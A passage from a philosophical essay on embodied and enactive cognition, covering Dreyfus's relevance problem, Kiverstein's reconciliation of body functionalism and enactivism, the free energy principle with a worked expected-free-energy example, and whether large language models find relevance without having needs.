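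In *Breaking the Waves*, Wheeler (2019) considers one candidate, the idea that some advanced thinking consists in combining symbols according to rules. A brain that is good at recognising patterns and a page of written symbols might together form a system that does this. If so, the symbols on the page would be part of the thinking. Wheeler claims only that an account psychologists developed for the brain could turn out to apply beyond it, not that this particular account is correct.

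In the same chapter he argues that the differences between brains and tools that second-wave theorists stress don't show that tools are parts of minds, because one can always say that the brain does the thinking and the tools support it. He leaves third-wave views aside, but the point seems to apply to them too, since a support can have a long history and can change the person who uses it. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein would object that this takes the brain-bound mind as the default. Wheeler accepts this default because of its record of success in cognitive science, and he thinks that anyone who wants to replace it must argue for doing so.

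His own argument works better for memory and calculation than for what Eva felt in Vancouver. Functionalists have long had trouble explaining why there is something it is like to be in a conscious state, and Wheeler claims only that extending the system beyond the skin doesn't make that problem worse.

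## The 2012 paper and its attempted reconciliation

Kiverstein published *The Meaning of Embodiment* in *Topics in Cognitive Science* in 2012, seven years before his book with Kirchhoff. He describes three views of what it means for cognition to be embodied, and argues that the disagreement centres on whether a science of embodied cognition can keep the computer theory of mind. He then tries to reconcile views that seem to conflict. This account relies on the paper's abstract and other scholars' reports. Kiverstein names only two of the three views in the abstract, body functionalism and body enactivism.

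A body functionalist thinks the body matters because it links outside resources for solving problems with the biological machinery inside, and so supports the computational circuits that carry out cognition. Ada's eyes and hands, for example, link her scratchpad with her brain. Kiverstein's definition mentions biological machinery, but functionalism implies multiple realizability, as Stapleton notes in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, so the inner part need not be biological. A machine without a living body could therefore have a mind, as long as something in it did the linking.

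A body enactivist argues that no computational account can explain the role of commonsense knowledge in everyday practical activity. As stated, this claim is only about computation, so it applies equally to a program on a desktop computer and to one that controls a robot with arms and legs. It leaves open whether a non-living machine that worked in some other way could have common sense.

In *Making Sense of (Autopoietic) Enactive Embodiment*, De Jesus reports Kiverstein's observation that the body is "the source of meaning" for enactivists who start from the self-production of living things. They would say that nothing matters to a machine without a living body. De Jesus gives the example of a robot that picks up empty cans. Even if it uses no internal symbols, its goal comes from its designer, and it has no standard of its own for success or failure. Kiverstein notes that this problem looks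 like the symbol-grounding problem, of how a computer's symbols could mean something to the computer itself, but he thinks it is more fundamental because it also arises for machines without symbols.

Kiverstein calls body enactivism and functionalism only "seemingly opposed" and announces an attempt to reconcile them, rather than siding with the living body against functionalism. He doesn't explain how in the abstract. Whether the two views can be reconciled depends largely on what the body enactivist says about common sense.

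### Knowing what matters

Marvin Minsky, who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, thought that a computer could acquire common sense from a few million facts about objects and their uses. The philosopher Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, replies that the real difficulty is knowing which facts matter in a given situation. This is the relevance problem. Minsky proposed to solve it with "frames", descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts normally relevant there. Kiverstein returned to the problem with Kirchhoff and Froese in 2022.

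Suppose a household robot enters a dark room where people are standing around a table with lit candles on it. If this is a birthday party, the robot should leave the lights off until someone has blown out the candles. If this is a power cut, it should fetch a torch. The robot has a frame for each situation and needs a rule for choosing between them, which might be to look for a cake. But there could be a cake on the table during a power cut, so the robot needs another rule for when a cake is a sign of a party, perhaps when people are singing. People might also sing to pass the time in the dark, so it needs a third rule about singing. Each new rule works only in some circumstances, which the robot must also recognise. Dreyfus concludes that a program using frames will face an endless regress.

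The relevance problem is a broad version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. The frame problem was originally the problem of stating in formal logic what an action leaves unchanged, such as the number of chairs in a room when a robot switches on the light. Wheeler (2008) uses the term in *Cognition in Context* for the general difficulty of explaining how a mechanical system can think and act in ways that suit its context. Jerry Fodor called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

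People don't consider everything either, but Wheeler argues that giving a machine rules of thumb and a limited memory wouldn't solve the problem, because choosing the right rule for the occasion is the same problem again. A shortcut that ignores context avoids this choice, but it may discard relevant facts along with irrelevant ones. Retrieving each fact and then checking whether it is relevant wouldn't help, since the machine would have to go through everything it knows.

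### Dreyfus's case against computational common sense

Wheeler finds several arguments in Dreyfus. One is that contexts are so interconnected that a full description of any of them might never end. Wheeler's computer, for example, is connected with writing papers, but also with computer games, with negotiating how long his son may play them, and so with being a good parent. Another is that skill is knowing how to do something, and no collection of facts adds up to that. The most important is that a computer begins with data that have no significance in themselves and must add significance by rules. Since the rules don't carry their own context either, the regress follows.

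Dreyfus, following Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, believes that people do not start from meaningless data. A teacher who knows a classroom attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard and ignores the chalk dust in the corners. If the room gets too warm, the teacher opens a window without first checking whether the words on the board have affected the temperature. Experience has changed how the room looks to the teacher, who therefore doesn't need to search for what matters.

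Dreyfus turns to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits for a theory of how a brain could do this. When a rabbit sniffs, activity across its whole olfactory bulb settles into one of several patterns that reflect what similar smells have meant to it before. Learning a new smell also changes the patterns for the smells it already knows. So a rabbit that smells a carrot can get ready to eat without looking up a fact about carrots.

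This is a good argument against programs that depend on hand-written facts and rules, but a weaker one against computation in general. Freeman programmed his model on a digital computer, and Dreyfus thought this might be a step towards better AI. In a note, Dreyfus proposed adding reinforcement learning to the model, a computational method in which a system learns from rewards what to do. His remaining objection was that a program would also need a model of a body very like ours, with our needs, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought nobody would ever build one. But this is a prediction about what engineers can achieve, and a model of a body need not be alive.

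The prediction now looks wrong, because large language models have since learned from text to respond sensibly in a wide range of everyday situations, although nobody listed the situations for them or gave them a detailed model of a human body. A body enactivist can still deny that anything matters to these models, but that is a different objection from saying they can't tell what is relevant.

### Wheeler's defence of some representations

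Wheeler accepts much of this criticism but denies that every representation leads to a regress. He distinguishes the problem of acting well within one context from the problem of moving between contexts.

For the first problem, he describes Barbara Webb's robotic model of how a female cricket finds a mate. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer a sound, and she moves towards that side. The nerve cells that connect her ears to her movements are timed to match the rhythm of the male's song. Sounds with another rhythm don't steer her, so she doesn't have to identify all the sounds around her and then decide which is relevant.

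The cricket's mechanism uses no representations, but a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built in 1992 does. It travels towards a light while avoiding obstacles. Its main visual system detects only relative motion, so it detects nothing when the robot stands still. During each movement, the robot uses this information to make a temporary map of the obstacles' directions from itself. It then chooses the heading closest to the light's direction that avoids every obstacle. The map records only that there is something to avoid in a certain direction, not an obstacle's shape or absolute position. Wheeler calls this an action-oriented representation. The robot needs no rule for when the map is relevant, because the map exists only as part of steering towards the light.

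Dreyfus objects that any system with representations must still work out which of them are relevant. Wheeler's robot example shows that this isn't always so, but its designers had already decided that only lights and obstacles would matter to the robot. Dreyfus had made a similar complaint about Rodney Brooks's robots, which used no internal model of the world and responded only to fixed features of it. He thought Brooks had avoided the frame problem without solving it.

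Moving between contexts is harder to explain. Rietveld describes typing with an apple and a glass of water nearby, and switching now and then to eating or drinking without thinking about it. Separate mechanisms for typing, eating and drinking would not explain how someone switches between them. Wheeler suggests that the switches may depend on continuous reciprocal causation, in which many parts of a system keep changing one another's effects. He finds this in GasNets, artificial neural networks in which simulated gases spread and alter how the units respond. He admits that the evidence is far from decisive. Researchers had used GasNets to control robots in homing and discrimination tasks, which are much simpler than the activities in Rietveld's example.

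Wheeler also accepts that this type of causation is not representational, because representations require parts that have fairly stable functions and pass information to one another. He therefore keeps a role for representations in acting within a context but not in moving from one context to another, which is less than a defender of the computational theory of mind would want.

### What a reconciliation would have to deliver

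Kiverstein sets no test for a successful reconciliation in the abstract, but his definitions suggest that it needs a computation that is sensitive to context without a prior list of what matters. It would not be enough to say that computation explains how Ada adds up her figures, while something else explains why she stops when she smells smoke. A body enactivist could accept that compromise without giving anything up, and the computer theory would no longer cover cognition as a whole.

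Dreyfus gives the example of someone betting on a horse, who usually considers its age, jockey, past performance and competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, and an experienced bettor who found this out could see that it mattered. Nobody could list all such facts in advance. The computation would have to let the allergy affect the bet without first checking everything else about the horse. Systems that learn are better candidates than systems of frames, because experience can change how they respond to things no programmer thought of.

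An enactivist who regards the body as the source of meaning would still be dissatisfied, since a system could assess the allergy perfectly and not care who won. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually chooses the reward, much as the designer of the can-collecting robot chooses its goal. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also criticizes robotics for often using the body mainly to carry out plans already computed, when the body should shape what the agent perceives as relevant.

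Body functionalism, as Kiverstein defines it, doesn't answer this, because linking inner and outer resources doesn't determine which of them matter. A functionalist could give the body a second role, making some outcomes better or worse for the system itself. The two views would then be much closer, but they would still disagree about whether only a living body could play that role, and the enactivist would have to explain what being alive adds beyond it.

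### Later uses of the classification

De Jesus divides accounts of embodiment into "mechanistic" and "phenomenal" ones, and cites Kiverstein's paper for a similar broad division. De Jesus counts Clark and Anthony Chemero as mechanistic because he thinks functionalism shapes how both understand the body. But Chemero wants to explain cognition without representations and Clark doesn't, so they are on opposite sides of Kiverstein's question about the computer theory of mind.

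De Jesus also doubts that the enactive account is adequate for human beings. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for any organism's meaningful interaction with its surroundings, whether the organism is a bacterium or a person. De Jesus argues that human sense-making depends on a background of cultural practices. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive common sense from life alone, since common sense includes things people learn from their culture, such as how to behave at a birthday party.

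Philosophers still disagree about whether a reconciliation is possible. In *Resolving Two Tensions in 4E Cognition Using Wide Computationalism*, Kersten, Dewhurst and Deane (2017) try to unite the embodied, extended and enactive approaches by arguing that computations can extend beyond the brain. This may settle where cognition happens, but a computation that extends into the world can still depend on a list of what matters.

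In *Extended Mind, Extended Conscious Mind, Enactivism*, Loughlin argues that the extended mind and at least one form of enactivism are irreconcilable. He thinks that Clark values the body only for its role in processing information, and he counters with an argument by Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. A tree's rings vary with its age, so we can use them to tell how old it is, but the rings aren't true or false. Hutto and Myin conclude that such correlations alone can't give a mental state its content.

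Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, avoids this difficulty by treating representational content as a tool that scientists use to describe a system, and by defining computation without reference to meaning. He also interprets the enactivism of self-producing systems as a form of functionalism whose crucial function is self-production or biological autonomy. On this reading, artificial minds made of any material are possible in principle if they have the right organization. But his account concedes a good deal to the enactivist. Computation without internal representations is no longer the usual computer theory of mind, and an ordinary computer, however well it judges what is relevant, doesn't produce or maintain itself.

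## What an artificial agent would need

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) argue that the information in a computer means something to its users but nothing to the computer itself. They ask how to build an artificial agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. They treat this question as another form of the relevance problem, and use "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably. They argue that a creature with needs doesn't have to search everything it knows for what is relevant, because its needs and its past already make some things in its surroundings stand out.

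Their proposal takes its account of what it is to have needs from enactivism, and its way of describing this mathematically from the free energy principle. Some recent critics consider these two theories incompatible.

### From metabolism to habits

Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed in 2009 that artificial agents should have two properties of living things. One is autonomy. An autonomous system consists of processes that keep one another going and would break down without this mutual support. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that react. The cell has to keep doing this to go on existing.

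The other property is adaptivity, which Ezequiel Di Paolo defined in 2005 as a system's capacity to regulate its states and its relation to the environment as it nears the limits of what it can survive. The system has to distinguish changes that bring it nearer to a limit from changes that take it further away, and act to reverse the dangerous ones. An autonomous system has something to lose, and adaptivity lets it treat events as good or bad before the loss happens. Froese and Ziemke thought that an agent with both properties would have its own point of view. Adaptivity also makes the agent's relation to its environment lopsided, because the agent adjusts the relation to suit itself, which enactivists call "interactional asymmetry".

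Building a machine that physically produces itself has proved difficult. In 2003, Di Paolo suggested that robots could acquire habits instead. Kiverstein and colleagues give the examples of smoking and drinking coffee in the morning. The nerves, muscles and surroundings that make a habit possible depend on its regular performance to remain stable, and the habit may die out if the person stops. The parts of a habit therefore sustain one another much as the parts of a cell do, and Kiverstein and colleagues call this sensorimotor autonomy. A robot without a metabolism might have it too, and might then judge situations by whether they help to keep its habits going.

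Smoking also shows that a habit can sustain itself while harming the organism. This helps robotics, since a robot's values wouldn't have to derive from survival, but it is doubtful whether a self-sustaining pattern is enough to make anything matter. A rut in a road sustains itself by guiding carts, which deepen it, and it would fade if the carts stopped coming, but nothing matters to the rut. Kiverstein and colleagues could reply that the rut regulates nothing and so lacks adaptivity, but then their argument depends mostly on adaptivity.

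### Free energy and what an agent expects

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle from the idea that anything that maintains its organization must keep returning to a limited range of states. Fish, for example, are nearly always in water, and a person's body temperature varies little. States outside this range are "surprising" in the technical sense that they are improbable for that type of system.

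An organism can't directly calculate how surprising its sensory state is, because it would have to consider every possible cause of that state. It can instead reduce its free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise and depends only on the organism's own sensory and internal states. It can do this through perceptual inference, changing its internal states to fit what it senses, or through active inference, acting so that it senses what it expects. "Expects" has an unusual meaning here. A hungry animal's blood sugar is about to leave the normal range, and eating prevents this. In the theory's terms, the animal expects to be fed and makes that expectation come true.

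The principle applies to much more than animals. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam affect each other through it until they swing in time, and a scientist can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference because neither pendulum can actively change its relation to the other. They call active inference "adaptive" in living things, which can choose between policies, or sequences of actions, based on the results they expect.

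An adaptive agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy. A standard formula for the expected free energy G of a policy π is:

G(π) = −E[log p(o)] − E[log q(s | o, π) − log q(s | π)]

Here o is what the agent will observe, s is a hidden fact about the world, and E is an average over what the agent predicts will happen under the policy. The term p(o) is high for observations the agent prefers. The average of log p(o) is the policy's instrumental value, or how well the agent expects the policy to satisfy its preferences. The second average compares the agent's beliefs about the hidden fact before and after the observation, and gives the policy's epistemic value, or how much the agent expects to learn. Both averages have a minus sign, so a policy with more of either value has a lower G.

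An invented example shows how the two values combine. A robot's preferences give 0.8 to getting a charge and 0.2 to not getting one. It knows that its old charger works three times in four, at random. A new charger either always works or never does, and the robot considers these equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the old charger's instrumental value is 0.75 × log(0.8) + 0.25 × log(0.2), or about −0.82. Its epistemic value is zero, because the robot has nothing to learn from it, so G is 0.82. The new charger's instrumental value is about −1.32, but its epistemic value is one bit, because trying it would show which type it is. Its G is therefore 0.32, and the robot tries it. If the new charger works, its G remains 0.32, because its instrumental value rises by one and its epistemic value falls to zero, and the robot keeps using it. If it doesn't work, its G rises to 2.32 and the robot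 goes back to the old one.

The robot thus explores when exploring is worthwhile, without a separate rule for curiosity. But someone had to choose the numbers 0.8 and 0.2. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* contrasts active inference with reinforcement learning, which relies on rewards defined from outside, because an active inference agent's goals are among its own prior beliefs. The goals are stored in a different place, but a designer who writes the prior beliefs still chooses them, just as one who writes the rewards does. For the goals to be the agent's own, they would have to come from its history, and the formula doesn't specify where they come from.

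### A simulated bacterium

Kiverstein and colleagues' main example is a simulation by Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*. Bacteria such as *E. coli* look for food by alternating between running, which moves them forward, and tumbling, which turns them in a new direction. The simulated bacterium chose between these two actions by expected free energy. It tumbled when it estimated that running had less value, learned about the effects of tumbling as it did so, and ran again once it had more to gain from running. It managed at least some of what real bacteria do, running towards food and tumbling away from harmful conditions.

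Tschantz and colleagues compared this strategy with pursuing only instrumental value, pursuing only epistemic value, and acting at random, to find out which led an agent to learn the most useful model of its world. They picked the bacterium because its behaviour is simple, and did not present the simulation as realistic.

Kiverstein and colleagues credit the simulated bacterium with adaptivity because it uses changes in free energy as feedback on how well it is doing and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. They regard it as a proof of concept for modelling sensorimotor autonomy, but not biological autonomy. It exists only in a computer, exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings and does not build itself.

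Even the claim about sensorimotor autonomy seems generous. They say themselves that a habit depends on being performed regularly. The bacterium switches sensibly between running and tumbling, but they give no reason to think that either action would fade if it weren't used, or that the bacterium would lose anything by failing to find food.

They also raise the objection that a model of autonomy need not be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence need not be intelligent. Perhaps real autonomy requires a material body. The answer may differ for metabolism and habits. A simulated metabolism, however accurate, produces no molecules, so it keeps nothing alive. But a habit is a pattern of activity, and if a program's connections grew stronger with use and decayed without it, such a pattern could really sustain itself inside a computer, even in a virtual world. Anyone who thinks habits are enough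 for a point of view should therefore accept that a virtual robot could have one, and anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that habits are enough.

Froese had argued for a stricter view in 2019 with Shigeru Taguchi. They said that an organism has concerns of its own because it exists through what it does, whereas a simulated agent doesn't bring about its own existence. They added that meaning can make no difference to an agent in a fully deterministic simulation, so designers would have to build in some indeterminacy. Designers could easily do this, for example by connecting the program to a source of random noise. But noise wouldn't give the program anything to lose, so the argument about existence is harder to answer.

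### Whether the mathematics fits living things

Kiverstein and colleagues admit that their case for modelling autonomy is informal. They rely on Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that statistically separate the inside of a system from the outside, so that someone who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the inside by examining the outside. They imagine a blanket around each process in an autonomous system. One process supports another if its outputs keep the other's inputs within the range the other needs. If every process has such support from others in the network, the whole system keeps itself going.

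Kathryn Nave objects that living things constantly replace their material, so a modeller can't place the Markov blankets without already knowing how the organism is organized. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that their network fits Nave's description of organisms as unstable structures that survive only through their own activity. The network does fit that description, but Nave's objection still applies because the modeller has to supply the organization.

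Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer argued in 2022 that the free energy principle has no room for history. A system that always returns to the same set of states after a disturbance soon loses all trace of it. Living things also change which states are possible for them, as when an insect goes through metamorphosis or a person learns a skill. Di Paolo and his co-authors think that adaptivity consists in such changes.

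Kiverstein and colleagues agree with this view of adaptivity, but they think only mere active inference excludes it. The past makes no difference to how the pendulums behave. An adaptive agent has to balance exploring against using what it knows. They argue that it therefore needs "metastable" dynamics, in which its parts repeatedly coordinate and drift apart without ever settling. They suggest that these dynamics are weaker in obsessive-compulsive disorder, which traps people in cycles of behaviour. This is a reasonable account of flexibility, but a system can keep moving through a fixed range of possible states without ever gaining new ones, whereas a caterpillar becomes able to fly. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody had yet built the formal models their reply calls for.

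Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, criticize the mathematics itself. Two of them, Tschantz and Buckley, had helped to build the simulated bacterium. The group examined simple linear systems subject to random noise, reasoning that if the principle's assumptions fail there, they are unlikely to hold in more complicated systems. Some of these systems had no Markov blanket. According to Kiverstein and colleagues' account of the argument, the principle also requires the blanket to rule out certain couplings between inside and outside that drive a system away from equilibrium. Systems that meet this requirement interact symmetrically with their environments. Adaptivity requires asymmetric interaction, so the principle would not apply to the agents that Kiverstein and colleagues want to describe.

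They reply that the critics take the model too literally. Modellers distort reality on purpose, and a real system can violate a model's assumptions for a time while conforming to them on average. This is often a good defence. Physicists can ignore friction when they calculate how fast a ball rolls down a steep slope, but not when they explain why the ball stops. Similarly, Kiverstein and colleagues can't ignore interactional asymmetry, because it is one of the things they want to explain.

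Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, grants that the critics' derivations are largely correct on two points, but conjectures that the principle will hold widely if theorists state it in terms of paths through time instead of states. This formulation might also suit an agent whose history matters, but it is still a conjecture and can't yet settle either objection.

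### Where the options come from

An agent needs a set of policies before it can compare them. Kiverstein and colleagues admit that most active inference models avoid this difficulty because their designers specify the possible actions in advance. The agent then gives more weight to actions whose results it can predict with confidence, or "precision". In an open-ended world the number of possible actions has no limit, so the agent faces the relevance problem again.

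Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, makes a similar objection to predictive theories in general, based on Dreyfus's criticism of AI. His example is Sherlock Holmes, who sees a ventilation shaft in "The Adventure of the Speckled Band" and thinks of a snake. A theory of probable inference can explain how Holmes weighs this idea against others, but he has to think of a snake first. One reply is that relevance simply is precision. Reynolds thinks the replies to his objection typically concede that prediction and inference are not enough by themselves.

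Kiverstein and colleagues hypothesise instead that an agent with sensorimotor autonomy will not usually face such open-ended problems, because its habits and skills already guide it towards some actions. Reynolds agrees with the spirit of much of this work. Habit explains why a smoker notices a lighter better than it explains how Holmes thought of a snake in a ventilation shaft, since he was presumably not used to finding them there.

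Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, draw the more radical conclusion that agency and cognition are not computational. They contrast the "large world" of organisms, where most problems are ill-defined, with the "small world" of an algorithm, where rules define every problem. They also argue that nothing can be relevant to a being that wants nothing, and that true motivation comes from having to keep oneself alive. In their view, the relevance problem never even arises for an algorithm. They accept that a computer can simulate parts of how organisms find what is relevant, but argue that no algorithm could capture the process completely.

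Kiverstein and colleagues could accept that organisms don't compute and still describe them formally, since equations can describe a planet's orbit without the planet calculating anything. But if relevance can't be formalized, as Jaeger and colleagues hold, then any formal theory of agency will leave out something essential. Jaeger and colleagues' argument about wanting is stronger than their argument about small worlds, since an algorithm can learn to handle problems nobody defined for it.

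### Competence without needs

Large language models test these theories because they have no living body. The 2022 paper doesn't discuss them, but Froese has since done so in *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*. He writes that the models show a linguistic competence that embodied and enactive theories had long considered impossible without a living being's perspective, and that they have effectively overcome the commonsense knowledge problem in practice. His view has changed considerably. In 2019 he and Taguchi doubted that deep neural networks addressed the problem of meaning, and he later argued with Durt and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, that the models' fluent output doesn't show understanding.

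Froese presents enactivists with a dilemma. Either language models can make sense of the world without a biological body, or their level of competence doesn't require sense-making. He chooses the first and proposes that language models are a new, non-biological type of sense-maker, embodied through technology. He thinks the second would threaten the view of Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Thompson that human cognition is bound up with lived experience.

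The second option seems to require enactivists to give up less. People might become competent speakers through lived experience, while a model does so by learning from what they wrote. Human cognition would still depend on experience, but enactivists could no longer treat competence as proof of experience.

Other writers question how much competence the models have shown. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that many claims about this competence wrongly assume that a natural language is complete and that a model can capture its essentials. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* distinguishes several meanings of "linguistic competence", from mastery of syntax alone to the way a child comes to use language through experience. These distinctions matter for a theory of human language, but they don't reduce the models' practical abilities.

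Those abilities now go well beyond conversation. The evaluator METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. It has found that the tasks models can complete about half the time are rapidly getting longer. A system that couldn't tell what was relevant to its task would make little progress on such work. But people set the tasks, and success at them is no evidence that the model needs anything. The numbers that make up a trained model don't decay when nobody uses it, and in ordinary use a good answer does nothing to preserve them. By the standards of the 2022 paper, such a model has neither autonomy nor self-sustaining habits.

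This is a problem for the paper because it treats meaning and relevance as the same thing. If a machine can find what is relevant to a task without having needs, then an engineer who wants a competent machine has no reason to give it needs. The enactive design principles would still bear on how something could come to matter to a machine, but an engineer could build one that acts sensibly without them.
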